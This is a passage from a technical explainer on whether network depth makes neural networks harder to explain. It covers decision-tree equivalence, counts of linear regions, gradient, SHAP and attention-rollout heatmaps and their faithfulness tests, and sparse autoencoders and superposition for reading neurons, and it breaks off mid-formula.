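The one-sentence explanation also depends on every layer being the same. If each of the 20 layers computed a different simple function, an exact description would need 20 short statements, still far fewer than a million. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the number of parameters grows linearly with the number of compositions. A network's weights describe it exactly, and each new layer adds its own weights to that description. At a fixed width, Kolmogorov complexity can therefore grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of layers. This limit is less reassuring for a large language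 model, where a single layer can have hundreds of millions of weights.

Depth might even help with explanation. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that deep networks suit problems such as vision and language because these problems are hierarchical, and layers can mirror that hierarchy by building increasingly abstract representations. If so, a deep network would have intermediate results that an explanation could name, while a shallow network with the same outputs might not. This is an unproven intuition that researchers have to check on real networks.

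### Rewriting a network as a decision tree

Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, showed how to turn a neural network into a decision tree with exactly the same outputs. For a ReLU network, the tree first tests whether each neuron in the first layer is on by comparing a weighted sum of the inputs with zero. Once it is known which of these neurons are on, the sums in the second layer are also weighted sums of the inputs, with weights found by multiplying the two layers' weights together. The tree continues this way through all the layers, and each leaf contains one linear function. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proved the equivalence formally.

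The decision tree equivalent to a ReLU network with *d* hidden neurons needs *d* tests on each path and can have 2^*d* leaves. This number depends on the total number of neurons, not their arrangement in layers, so wide, shallow networks have the same problem as deep ones. Aytekin notes that 64 neurons in the first layer alone would give the tree 2^64 branches, or about 18 quintillion. Most large language models use smooth alternatives to ReLU, for which the tree is infinitely wide.

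Many branches can be unnecessary. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden neurons to compute *x*² and got a tree with 16 leaves. Some of its tests were redundant, since an input below −1.16 must also be below 0.32. Removing them left five leaves. The smaller tree revealed a flaw in the network, which was that the boundaries between its linear pieces were not symmetrical around zero even though *x*² is.

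This kind of cleaning is unlikely to make the method practical for large networks. In a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons, even the path for a single input would involve that many tests. Converting a network into a tree also discards the parameter sharing that makes the network compact. In *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, Lee and Jaakkola (2019) used networks to represent trees and showed that *M* neurons are enough for a tree with 2^*M* leaves because the branches share parameters.

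### How many regions trained networks have

Telgarsky chose the tent network's weights by hand, and the construction is fragile. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) reports that adding slight random noise to the weights and biases of such a network greatly reduced its number of linear pieces.

They also proved that in a network with random initial weights, the average number of regions along a line through the input space grows in proportion to the number of neurons. A neuron creates a boundary wherever its sum crosses zero. To create many boundaries along the line, its sum would have to cross zero many times, which requires very large or carefully coordinated weights. In experiments with networks learning to recognise handwritten digits, the number of regions along a line stayed close to the number of neurons throughout training.

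Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, extended this to inputs with more dimensions. For *N* neurons and a much smaller number of inputs *n*, they estimate that the average number of regions is about

*N*^*n* / *n*!

The number of layers does not appear in this formula. For a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons, it gives 96² / 2, or 4,608 regions. A simple upper limit for the same network is 529³, or about 148 million, because each of the three layers can cut a region with 32 lines into at most 529 parts. Hanin and Rolnick tried to increase the number of regions by training the network to memorise random labels for thousands of points. The number rose by only a small factor, and training failed when there were too many points.

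These experiments used small, fully connected networks. The proofs assume that different layers don't share weights and that the network's gradients and biases are well behaved, which training does not guarantee. Hanin and Rolnick expected similar results for convolutional networks and for networks with residual connections, a group that includes transformers, but had not checked the details.

Their results also don't make it practical to list every region when inputs have many dimensions, whether the network is deep or shallow. An image of a handwritten digit, for example, has 784 pixels, and a single hidden layer of 96 neurons will typically divide the space of all such inputs into 2^96 regions, or about 8 × 10^28. A deep network with 96 neurons cannot have more regions than that.

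### The cost of answering questions about a network

Most users want the answer to a specific question rather than a complete list of cases. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares models by how hard it is for a computer to answer such questions exactly. Its models have yes-or-no inputs and outputs, like the lending model with 20 facts about each applicant. In the table, "fast" means the computing time grows at most as a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no known method achieves this in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

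| Question about a decision | Decision trees | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of facts that would have to change to reverse it? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Does a given set of facts guarantee it? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | Hard | Fast | Harder still |
| If only some facts are known, how many combinations of the others lead to approval? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

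A linear model is hard to analyse in one respect, though people usually consider it readable. Turning a network into a decision tree would not generally give faster answers, because the tree can be exponentially larger than the network.

The questions are already hard for ReLU networks with only a few layers, so the table cannot distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues therefore used a finer classification, in which the number of facts that may change is a separate and usually small quantity. They showed that finding the smallest change is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, given an unproved assumption about complexity classes and weights of restricted precision. This supports the premise that depth makes explanation harder, but only for one question and in the worst case. A trained network may be much easier to analyse. Barceló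 and colleagues also do not present computational difficulty as a measure of human understanding.

For the lending model, a computer could try all of the roughly one million combinations of facts. With 100 facts, there would be about 10^30 combinations, so the worst case could matter in practice.

### The size of exact logical explanations

Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) tested the practical limits of exact explanations in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*. Each explanation is a formula that guarantees the same classification for every input that satisfies it. One of their examples is a toy network with two hidden neurons and three inputs, each between 0 and 4. One valid explanation is that the network always assigns inputs to the first class if 2*x*₁ + *x*₃ is positive and *x*₂ is no larger than *x*₁ + *x*₃.

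The experiments used image classifiers with 1 to 14 layers and medical classifiers with 1 to 8 layers, usually with 50 neurons in each hidden layer. An earlier method, which gave the whole network to a logical solver, never finished within the time limits of 5 to 15 minutes on networks with more than four layers. The new method can hold neurons in the on or off state they have for the given input, which leaves the solver far fewer possibilities to consider. The formula remains correct because it includes the conditions that keep those neurons in the same state. This made explanations possible for much deeper networks, although some versions still timed out.

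The formulas produced by Kolárik and colleagues take up to tens or hundreds of megabytes. VeriX, a rival tool, produces explanations of a few kilobytes, but these cover fewer inputs and do not capture relationships between them. This size gap is therefore due to the difference in methods and does not measure how one kind of explanation grows with depth. Kolárik and colleagues relate the size of their formulas to both the model and its input.

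A rough calculation suggests why the formulas are so long. A network with 14 layers of 50 neurons has 700 neurons, and the image classifiers have up to 3,072 inputs. Writing every neuron's on-or-off condition in terms of those inputs can take about 2 million coefficients, while the network itself has fewer than 200,000 weights. This part of the formula grows in proportion to the number of neurons, not exponentially.

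From an explanation of a digit, a computer can calculate in a few seconds how far each pixel could darken without changing the classification, and display the result as an image, so nobody has to read the formula itself. Adding layers made the explanations harder to compute, but in the examples that Kolárik and colleagues show, the images for networks with four layers look similar to those for networks with one, and aren't noticeably more complicated. The examples cover only three digits, which is a small sample.

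### How language models use their layers

Modern language models are much deeper than these classifiers. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) asked whether extra layers let a model perform new kinds of computation or spread the same computation over more steps. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model with 80 layers (counting each block as one layer).

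Researchers skipped one layer of a language model at a time and measured how the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half had large effects on later layers. Layers in the second half had little influence on one another. They still mattered for predicting the current token, but apart from a few near the end, they barely affected predictions for later tokens. The researchers also converted the residual stream into a prediction after every layer. From about halfway through, these predictions increasingly resembled the final one. The second half of the model seems mainly to adjust the probabilities of the next token.

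Csordás and colleagues found no increase in the model's reliance on later layers as mathematics problems got harder or as questions required linking more facts. A model that solves problems in steps should rely more on later layers when a question has more steps.

Csordás and colleagues then compared two Qwen 2.5 models of different depths, with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. They tried to predict the activations in each layer of the larger model from those in each layer of the smaller one, using a linear formula. The predictions were best between layers at the same relative position, such as halfway through each model. They conclude that the deeper model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers.

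If they are right, doubling a network's layers does not necessarily double the number of ideas to explain, and an interface could treat several layers as one step. But similar activations do not prove that two models compute them in the same way. Many of the measurements also come from ten mathematics problems, and an average over a layer could hide a small mechanism that matters for a particular answer. The experiment that swapped the Texas and California features is evidence that models sometimes use one result to compute another.

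Csordás and colleagues compared 132 language models and found that deeper ones generally performed better, even after accounting for other aspects of scale. In smaller models that they trained from scratch on mathematics, later steps of a calculation did use more layers. How a model uses its depth may therefore depend on its training and architecture.

The number of layers also understates how many steps a model can take. When a model writes out its reasoning, each new token becomes an input to the first layer. An 80-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens before answering can pass information through up to 80,000 layers in sequence, although between passes some of that information has to go through the written text.

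### Depth, width and routing

A network's size depends on its width as well as its depth, though people discussing very deep networks often treat depth and size as the same thing. If each of a simple network's *L* layers has *w* neurons, and each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, the network has about *L* × *w*² weights, so doubling the depth doubles the number of weights, while doubling the width quadruples it. A fair test of depth has to keep the other quantities fixed, as Hanin and Rolnick did when they compared networks with the same number of neurons. Kolárik and colleagues added 50 neurons with every layer, so their networks' longer computing times could reflect the number of neurons as well as the depth.

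Some architectures add weights without adding layers. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small component called a router chooses which of them process each token. If a model chooses two of eight experts in each of 32 layers, a token can take 28^32 routes, or about 2 × 10^46. As with linear regions, listing all the routes is impossible, but recording one token's route takes only 32 short entries. The record would show which experts were active but not what they computed.

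Some designs, such as MoEUT, combine mixture-of-experts routing with repeated layers. MoEUT applies the same group of layers several times, much as the tent network repeats one function. When Csordás and colleagues tested it, it used more of its depth than a standard transformer did, and how much it used seemed to depend more on the problem. Repetition also leaves fewer distinct layers to explain, but each may have to compute different things on different passes.

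## Heatmaps and feature scores for single predictions

Heatmaps and feature scores for a single prediction stay the same size however deep the network is. An image of 784 pixels gets 784 scores whether the network has 3 layers or 300. Each score is usually an exact measurement of something narrow, such as the effect of a tiny change in one pixel. Readers make errors when they take the score to mean that the pixel was important, and extra layers can make some of these errors more likely.

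### Gradient heatmaps

A gradient heatmap gives feature *j* the score

*g*_*j* = ∂*f* / ∂*x*_*j*

which is the rate at which the output *f* changes when feature *j* changes slightly and the others stay fixed. To calculate it, software runs the input through the network and stores the activations. It then works backwards from the output, one layer at a time, computing how much a slight change in each activation would alter the output. A single backward pass gives the scores for every pixel, and the display shows larger scores in stronger colours.

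Take a lending network with one ReLU neuron, which measures income and savings in tens of thousands of dollars:

*f* = ReLU(2 × income + savings − 2)

An applicant with an income of 2 and savings of 1 gets an output of 3. The neuron is on, so the gradient is 2 for income and 1 for savings. For an applicant with no income and savings of 1, the neuron is off and both gradients are zero. Slight changes to income or savings would not change this applicant's output, but an income of 2 would raise it from 0 to 3.

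Some methods try to avoid this problem by using gradients at points further from the input. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as an input of all zeros, to the real input. It then multiplies each feature's average gradient by the feature's difference from its baseline value.

### SHAP scores

SHAP borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a payout among players. With *d* features, the score of feature *j* is

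φ_*j* = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* and *j*) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum covers every set *S* of features that leaves out *j*, and |*S*| is the number of features in the set. The value *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when the features in *S* keep their real values and the others take values from reference data. The score is therefore the average change in output when feature *j* joins the others, over all the orders in which they could join.

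With zero income and savings as the reference, the lending network starts at 0. Adding the applicant's income first raises the output by 2, and adding it after the savings raises the output by 3, so income scores 2.5. Savings add 0 if they come first and 1 if they come second, so they score 0.5. Other methods give different scores for the same prediction:

| Method | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
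| Gradient | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 4 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zero | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| SHAP, baseline of zero | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP, baseline of 1 for both | 2 | 0 |

Every row is correct by its own definition. In the last row, savings get a score of zero because the applicant and the reference applicant have the same savings, although another $10,000 would raise the output by 1. Such disagreements are common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

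SHAP scores also depend on the network's outputs for inputs that may never occur. Even if income and tax always rise together, the usual version of SHAP runs the network on imaginary applicants with high incomes and no tax. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) gives an example in which changing a model's outputs on such inputs changes the scores but not the prediction for any realistic input.

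The formula requires 2^*d* sets of features for *d* features, or about a million for 20, so software normally estimates the scores from a sample. Even then, *AtMan* (2023) estimates that SHAP and LIME, a similar method, can need several hundred thousand runs of the model, and describes this as impractical for large language models.

### Attention maps and mixed tokens

An attention map displays numbers that a transformer already calculates when it runs. For each token, an attention layer compares a vector derived from that token's stream with vectors from the others. It converts the results into weights that add up to 1, which determine how much information it copies from each position. A layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel, so displays often average their weights.

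In the first layer, attention to a position is attention to the word there. In later layers, the residual stream at that position also contains information from other words. In "the key to the cabinets", for example, layer 1 may copy information from "key" into the stream at "cabinets". If another token then attends to "cabinets" in layer 2, the attention heatmap highlights "cabinets", even if the useful information came from "key".

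In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) measured this effect in a six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn to see how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared these changes with the attention weights. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

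Their remedy, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the original words. If *W* is a layer's table of attention weights, averaged over heads, and *I* is the identity matrix, which represents each token keeping its own information, rollout uses

*A* = 0.5*W* + 0.5*I*

and multiplies these tables together across the layers. If "cabinets" gives all its attention to "key" in layer 1, rollout counts its stream as half "key" and half "cabinets". A token that copies from "cabinets" in layer 2 then gets half of that information from "key". By the last layer, rollout's correlation with the blanking test was 0.71, so much of the decline came from reading later maps as if they still referred to the original words.

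Rollout was less successful on DistilBERT, a pretrained language model that Abnar and Zuidema tested on film reviews. At the last layer, its correlation with gradient scores was 0.13, compared with 0.09 for raw attention. Rollout ignores what the MLPs compute and assumes that attention always contributes half of the stream. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the network's internal vectors change. In image classifiers, rollout gives the same map whichever class scores highest (*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, 2026), so it can't show why the model chose one class over another.

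### Why gradients can become noisier with depth

Gradient heatmaps of deep networks often look like scattered dots. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) showed how depth can make gradients erratic. In a ReLU network, the gradient is a sum over the paths from input to output that pass only through active neurons. If two inputs each activate half the neurons in every layer, and a quarter are active for both, then half of the neurons active for one input are also active for the other. Across *L* layers, only 1/2^*L* of one input's active paths are also active for the other.

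In a network with random initial weights, 1/2^*L* is also the correlation between the two inputs' gradients. After 10 layers it is about 0.001, so one input's heatmap is almost useless for predicting the other's. When Balduzzi and colleagues gradually varied the single input of a 24-layer network, the network's gradient resembled white noise.

Residual connections, such as those that form a transformer's residual stream, greatly reduce the problem. With batch normalisation, which rescales activations, they make the correlation fall roughly as 1/√*L*, where *L* is the number of layers. At 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network scales each layer's contribution down to a tenth. However, the theorem doesn't cover attention layers.

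These results describe networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected the noise to decrease as a network learns. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) found that depth had little effect on how grainy the heatmaps were for trained image classifiers. The two findings are compatible, because graininess is a difference between neighbouring pixels in one heatmap, while Balduzzi and colleagues compared gradients for different inputs. Most of the classifiers trained in the 2025 study also had only three to five layers. The evidence that depth makes gradients noisier is therefore strong for plain, untrained networks but much weaker for the networks people use.

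### What smoothing removes

Designers often smooth a grainy heatmap to make it easier to read. SmoothGrad, for example, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients. This average is the gradient of a different function, whose output at each point is the network's average output nearby.

The two functions can behave very differently. In the 20-layer tent network, the slope is either 1,048,576 or −1,048,576 at almost every input. The slopes cancel out when averaged over a whole number of tents, so the smoothed score is zero. A reader might conclude that the input has no effect, even though the output is extremely sensitive to it.

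Mehrpanah and colleagues measured this trade-off with a quantity called expected frequency, which is high when a heatmap's values change sharply between neighbouring pixels. They defined the explanation gap as

gap = |expected frequency of the plain gradient − expected frequency of the method's heatmap|

and used it as a measure of lost faithfulness. For a small ReLU image classifier, the plain gradient had an expected frequency of 0.390, on a scale that matters only for comparisons. SmoothGrad reduced this to 0.286, a gap of 0.104. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, had a gap of 0.097, and Integrated Gradients had a gap of only 0.007 but was just as grainy as the plain gradient.

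The results varied between architectures. On ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier with residual connections, SmoothGrad's gap was 0.017, while Grad-CAM's was 0.130. On a vision transformer, the gaps were 0.001 and 0.041. A designer therefore can't assume a smoothing method will be equally faithful to every network.

The gap can reveal that a method has removed detail, but a small gap doesn't prove that a heatmap is faithful. The measure is unaffected when a pattern shifts across the image, which Mehrpanah and colleagues count as an advantage. A heatmap that highlighted the right shape in the wrong place could therefore have a gap of zero, even though it would be seriously misleading.

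Another option is to make the network itself smoother. Replacing ReLU with a rounded version reduced the plain gradient's expected frequency from 0.390 to 0.202. There was no gap, because the heatmap needed no further smoothing. But when Mehrpanah and colleagues trained such networks for longer, the smoother ones were less accurate.

### Testing whether scores have the right sign

A heatmap can highlight a word that influenced the prediction but give the wrong impression of its direction. In a negative review that mentions "good service" and "horrible garbage", both phrases may matter, but only one supports the negative prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, designed a check for such errors:

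1. Find the word or image region with the largest score, ignoring its sign.
2. Remove it and measure the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction.
3. Count a violation if the score was positive but confidence rose, or if the score was negative but confidence fell.

They repeated the removal in three ways and averaged the results, because removing a word can create an unnatural input. Altogether they tested nine methods on eight model architectures and nine datasets. These are the average violation rates for some of the methods:

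| Method | Simpler attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Raw attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Input × gradient | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Attention × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Attention rollout | not applicable | 43.4% |

On transformers, most of these methods did little better than random scores. The best result was 21.2%, from a method that combines attention weights and gradients across all the layers. Raw attention weights are never negative, so they can't mark a word as evidence against the prediction. On Yelp reviews, multiplying attention by the sign of its gradient reduced violations from 31% to 16%, and using the full gradient reduced them to 2%.

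The difference between the columns isn't necessarily due to depth, because the transformers answered questions about images, while the simpler models worked on a wider range of tasks, many involving only text. Liu and colleagues therefore also varied the number of nonlinear layers in four simpler models, which combined convolutional or recurrent networks with two types of attention. The models rated the sentiment of reviews on a five-point scale, using 650,000 training examples from Yelp and 6,355 from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). On both datasets, violations tended to increase with the number of layers for almost every method.

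This is fairly direct evidence that depth can make feature scores less faithful. A plausible reason is that a gradient describes tiny changes, while removing a word is a large one, and each nonlinear layer can change the slope along the way. But adding layers also adds weights, and the experiment did not include transformers. The test also checks only the sign of the largest score, so a method could pass and still rank the other words badly.

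### Heatmaps that barely depend on the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. It replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output, and recalculated the heatmaps. Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially, but those from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values on the backward pass, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. The Guided Backpropagation heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

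In an Integrated Gradients heatmap of a bird, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the randomisation began, but the bird's outline remained visible. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the input, which can copy an object's shape into the heatmap whatever the network has learned, so a viewer might find such a heatmap convincing.

The outcome also depends on the images and the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the check. Failing the original check is therefore a warning about a particular use of the method. A heatmap that passes depends on the model's weights but may still misrepresent them.

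### When an explanation narrows down the possibilities

An explanation can be faithful and still tell the reader nothing new. Günther and colleagues give the example of one that repeats the model's output, and propose a stricter standard based on what the reader already knows about the model. Let *F* be the set of functions that the model might be computing. After seeing the output for an input *x*₀, the reader can rule out all functions with a different output there, which leaves the set *F*_predict. The explanation may rule out more functions, leaving *F*_explain.

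Counting the functions is not enough, because an explanation might exclude only a few irrelevant ones. Günther and colleagues therefore use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can match random labels:

R_*n*(*F*) = the average, over random inputs and labels, of the highest value of (1/*n*) Σ σ_*i* *f*(*x*_*i*) that any *f* in *F* can reach

Here a coin toss sets each label σ_*i* to 1 or −1. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can match any labels has a complexity of 1, and a set with only one function has a complexity of 0. An explanation is informative if

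R_*n*(*F*_explain) < R_*n*(*F*_predict)

If the reader knows that the model is linear, its output and gradient at one input identify it completely, so the complexity falls to zero. But if the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1, the gradient is not informative. Any such function that matches the random labels and has the right output at *x*₀ can be bent in a tiny region around *x*₀ to give it the required gradient, without changing its value at any labelled point. The functions that remain can therefore match random labels as well as before.

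SHAP uses information from much further away, but it fails for decision trees of unlimited depth. A feature's SHAP score at *x*₀ depends only on the model's overall average and its outputs at inputs that share at least one exact feature value with *x*₀. A deep enough tree can put each labelled point in its own tiny box that contains none of those inputs, so it can match the labels while keeping the required SHAP scores.

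Extra guarantees can make these explanations informative:

- Gradients are informative if there are known limits on how steep the function is and how quickly its slope can change. A limit on steepness alone is not enough.
- If only the steepness has a known limit, a gradient is still informative if it comes with a guarantee of how far it can vary within a stated distance of the input.
- SHAP scores are informative for decision trees with a known maximum depth, provided that the complexity measure uses enough points.

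In the last guarantee, depth means the number of tests on a path through the tree, not the number of layers in a network. Aytekin's method can turn even a network with one hidden layer into a very deep tree. The tests in that tree also combine several features, whereas the guarantee covers trees that test one feature at a time. The guarantee therefore doesn't show that SHAP works for shallow networks and fails for deep ones.

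The number of layers matters more for the guarantees about gradients. If each layer can double the size of a change, 20 layers can multiply it by more than a million. A developer could state that limit truthfully, but users would learn little from it about how the network behaves even slightly away from the input. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their standard doesn't measure how informative an explanation is, so a reduction in complexity could meet the standard even if it were useless in practice.

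Their title also overstates their results. A rule that guarantees the same classification throughout a region is informative even for decision trees of unlimited depth. The logical formulas of Kolárik and colleagues provide this guarantee for neural networks, although the formulas can be extremely long.

### Why a positive score may not mean "more is better"

An applicant might use feature scores to decide whether saving more money would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can't reliably answer such questions for flexible models. The theorem covers every method that treats features separately when the model does and is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average baseline output.

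For example, the tent map outputs 0.8 for an input of 0.6 and 0 for a baseline of 0. Because it has only one feature, any complete method must give that feature a score of 0.8. The tent map is decreasing at 0.6, so a slightly larger input would lower the output, even though the positive score might suggest the opposite. The score describes the difference from the baseline, but the applicant wants to know how a small change in the input would affect the output.

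More generally, for any score and any behaviour near an input, there is a model with both, so someone who sees only the score can't be sure of beating guessing on every such model. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight standard datasets, since these might have been easier to explain than the worst case. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing at identifying which direction of change would increase the output and detecting whether a feature mattered locally. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

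Correlated features cause a separate problem when people compare models. If income and tax carry the same information, one network may rely on income and an equally accurate one on tax. A faithful ranking must then differ between the two networks, so it can't be stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in this situation. A heatmap of one trained network is therefore weak evidence about which features matter in the data.

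### What a heatmap can reliably show

These displays accurately show what they are defined to measure. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a gradient correctly shows whether the output responds to a small enough change in one feature, but it doesn't show how small the change must be. SHAP, when calculated exactly, correctly divides the difference between an output and a stated baseline among the features. If a model adds up separate contributions from its features, SHAP also recovers each contribution relative to its average. An attention map shows which positions a layer copied information from.

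For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on altered inputs. To test how small changes in a feature affect an output, they made 20 copies of the input, varied that feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and compared the outputs. A deeper network doesn't require more runs, although each run takes longer.

The number of runs depends on how many features the question involves. Testing each pixel of a 784-pixel image at 20 values takes 15,680 runs. Testing every pair of pixels, with 20 values for each pixel, would take about 123 million. A heatmap can suggest which features to test first. If it highlights the snow behind a husky, a developer can replace the snow with grass and see whether the classifier still recognises the dog.

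## Reading the individual neurons of large networks

A heatmap scores a network's inputs and leaves out everything between them and the output. A more ambitious interface would describe the network's own neurons. If each neuron had an accurate one-line label, the interface could list the labels of those most active when a model answered "Austin". Many researchers gave up on this idea because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In the autumn of 2026, three studies reported that neurons in large language models are much easier to label than they had seemed, but other researchers disputed how much the labels help people understand a model.

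### Why neurons seemed unreadable

A well-known unreadable neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. A reader can't tell from the label "cat faces or car fronts" which of the two the neuron has detected in a given image.

Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer. Its median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, an OpenAI project that used a language model to describe neurons found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, gives both figures in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*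 (2026).

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by using the same neurons for unrelated concepts. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Story So Far* illustrates this with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Neuron 1 is then active for both cats and chairs, so anyone who studies it alone will be confused. Using pairs greatly increases the network's capacity, since 10,000 neurons form about 50 million pairs.

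A study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers, treats each concept as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Concepts whose directions are not quite at right angles interfere slightly with one another, but this does little harm if each input involves only a few of them.

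### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is correct, researchers have to separate the overlapping concepts before they can label anything. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. It takes a vector of activations *x* and computes

*h* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

*x′* = *Dh* + *c*

where *h* lists how active each feature is, *x′* is the reconstruction of *x*, and training sets the values of *E*, *b*, *D* and *c*. Each column of *D* is one dictionary entry, and there are usually far more entries than neurons. In a standard version, training minimises

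|*x* − *x′*|² + λ × (the sum of the entries of *h*)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second penalises using many features at once. The number λ sets the balance between them.

In the example with three neurons, a picture of a cat on a chair would produce the activations (2, 1, 1), because neuron 1 takes part in both concepts. None of the three neurons identifies a concept on its own. A dictionary with the entries (1, 1, 0) for "cat", (1, 0, 1) for "chair" and (0, 1, 1) for "bread" would break these activations down into one unit of "cat" and one of "chair".

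Bricken and colleagues extracted many interpretable features in this way from the same one-layer model whose neurons had scored badly. But a sparse autoencoder only approximates the activations, sometimes poorly. Researchers measure a language model's errors by its loss, which is the log perplexity averaged over many tokens. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated the effect of replacing a language model's residual stream at a single layer with its reconstruction by one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time. The loss usually rose to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a computation through several layers requires several sparse autoencoders, which could raise the loss further.

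Finding readable features is also not enough to show that the method works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, as can feature attribution, probes (small classifiers trained to read a property off the activations) and even some causal analyses. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations. The researchers deliberately did not correct for the large number of comparisons, so standard analyses found areas of the salmon's brain whose signals predicted the emotions in the pictures.

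Some of the structure in a random network's features may come from the text. Even a random network gives the same word the same starting vector every time, so a sparse autoencoder could find a feature that is active whenever "Colorado" appears. The label "Colorado" would be accurate, but it wouldn't describe anything the network had learned. The features of trained networks may still be real, but to show this, researchers need to find that the same method does worse on a random network, or that the trained network's features have effects that a random network's features lack.

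### Cammarata's case against superposition

Cammarata, who now works at the AI startup Goodfire, helped discover some of the original evidence for superposition and argued in October 2026 that the field had misread it. For example, Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Researchers can test this claim with pictures that contain V shapes but no cats or cars. A V detector should respond to them, while a neuron that merely combines the two concepts should not.

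In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found another example in InceptionV1, a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now points out that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

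When researchers first studied the last layer of InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata later retrained the model with architectural changes that others had developed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Between 99% and 100% of the last layer's neurons were then easy to interpret. The original layer was therefore hard to interpret because it had learned poorly, and adding depth does not have to make neurons hard to interpret.

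Cammarata also trained versions of the model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large version had separate neurons for specific cars. If superposition happens because networks run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have had the most arbitrary mixtures of concepts instead.

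Language models are harder to assess, partly because their neurons have a more complicated structure than those in the ReLU networks described earlier. In many current models, a neuron that receives the stream *x* computes

*a* = SiLU(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*)

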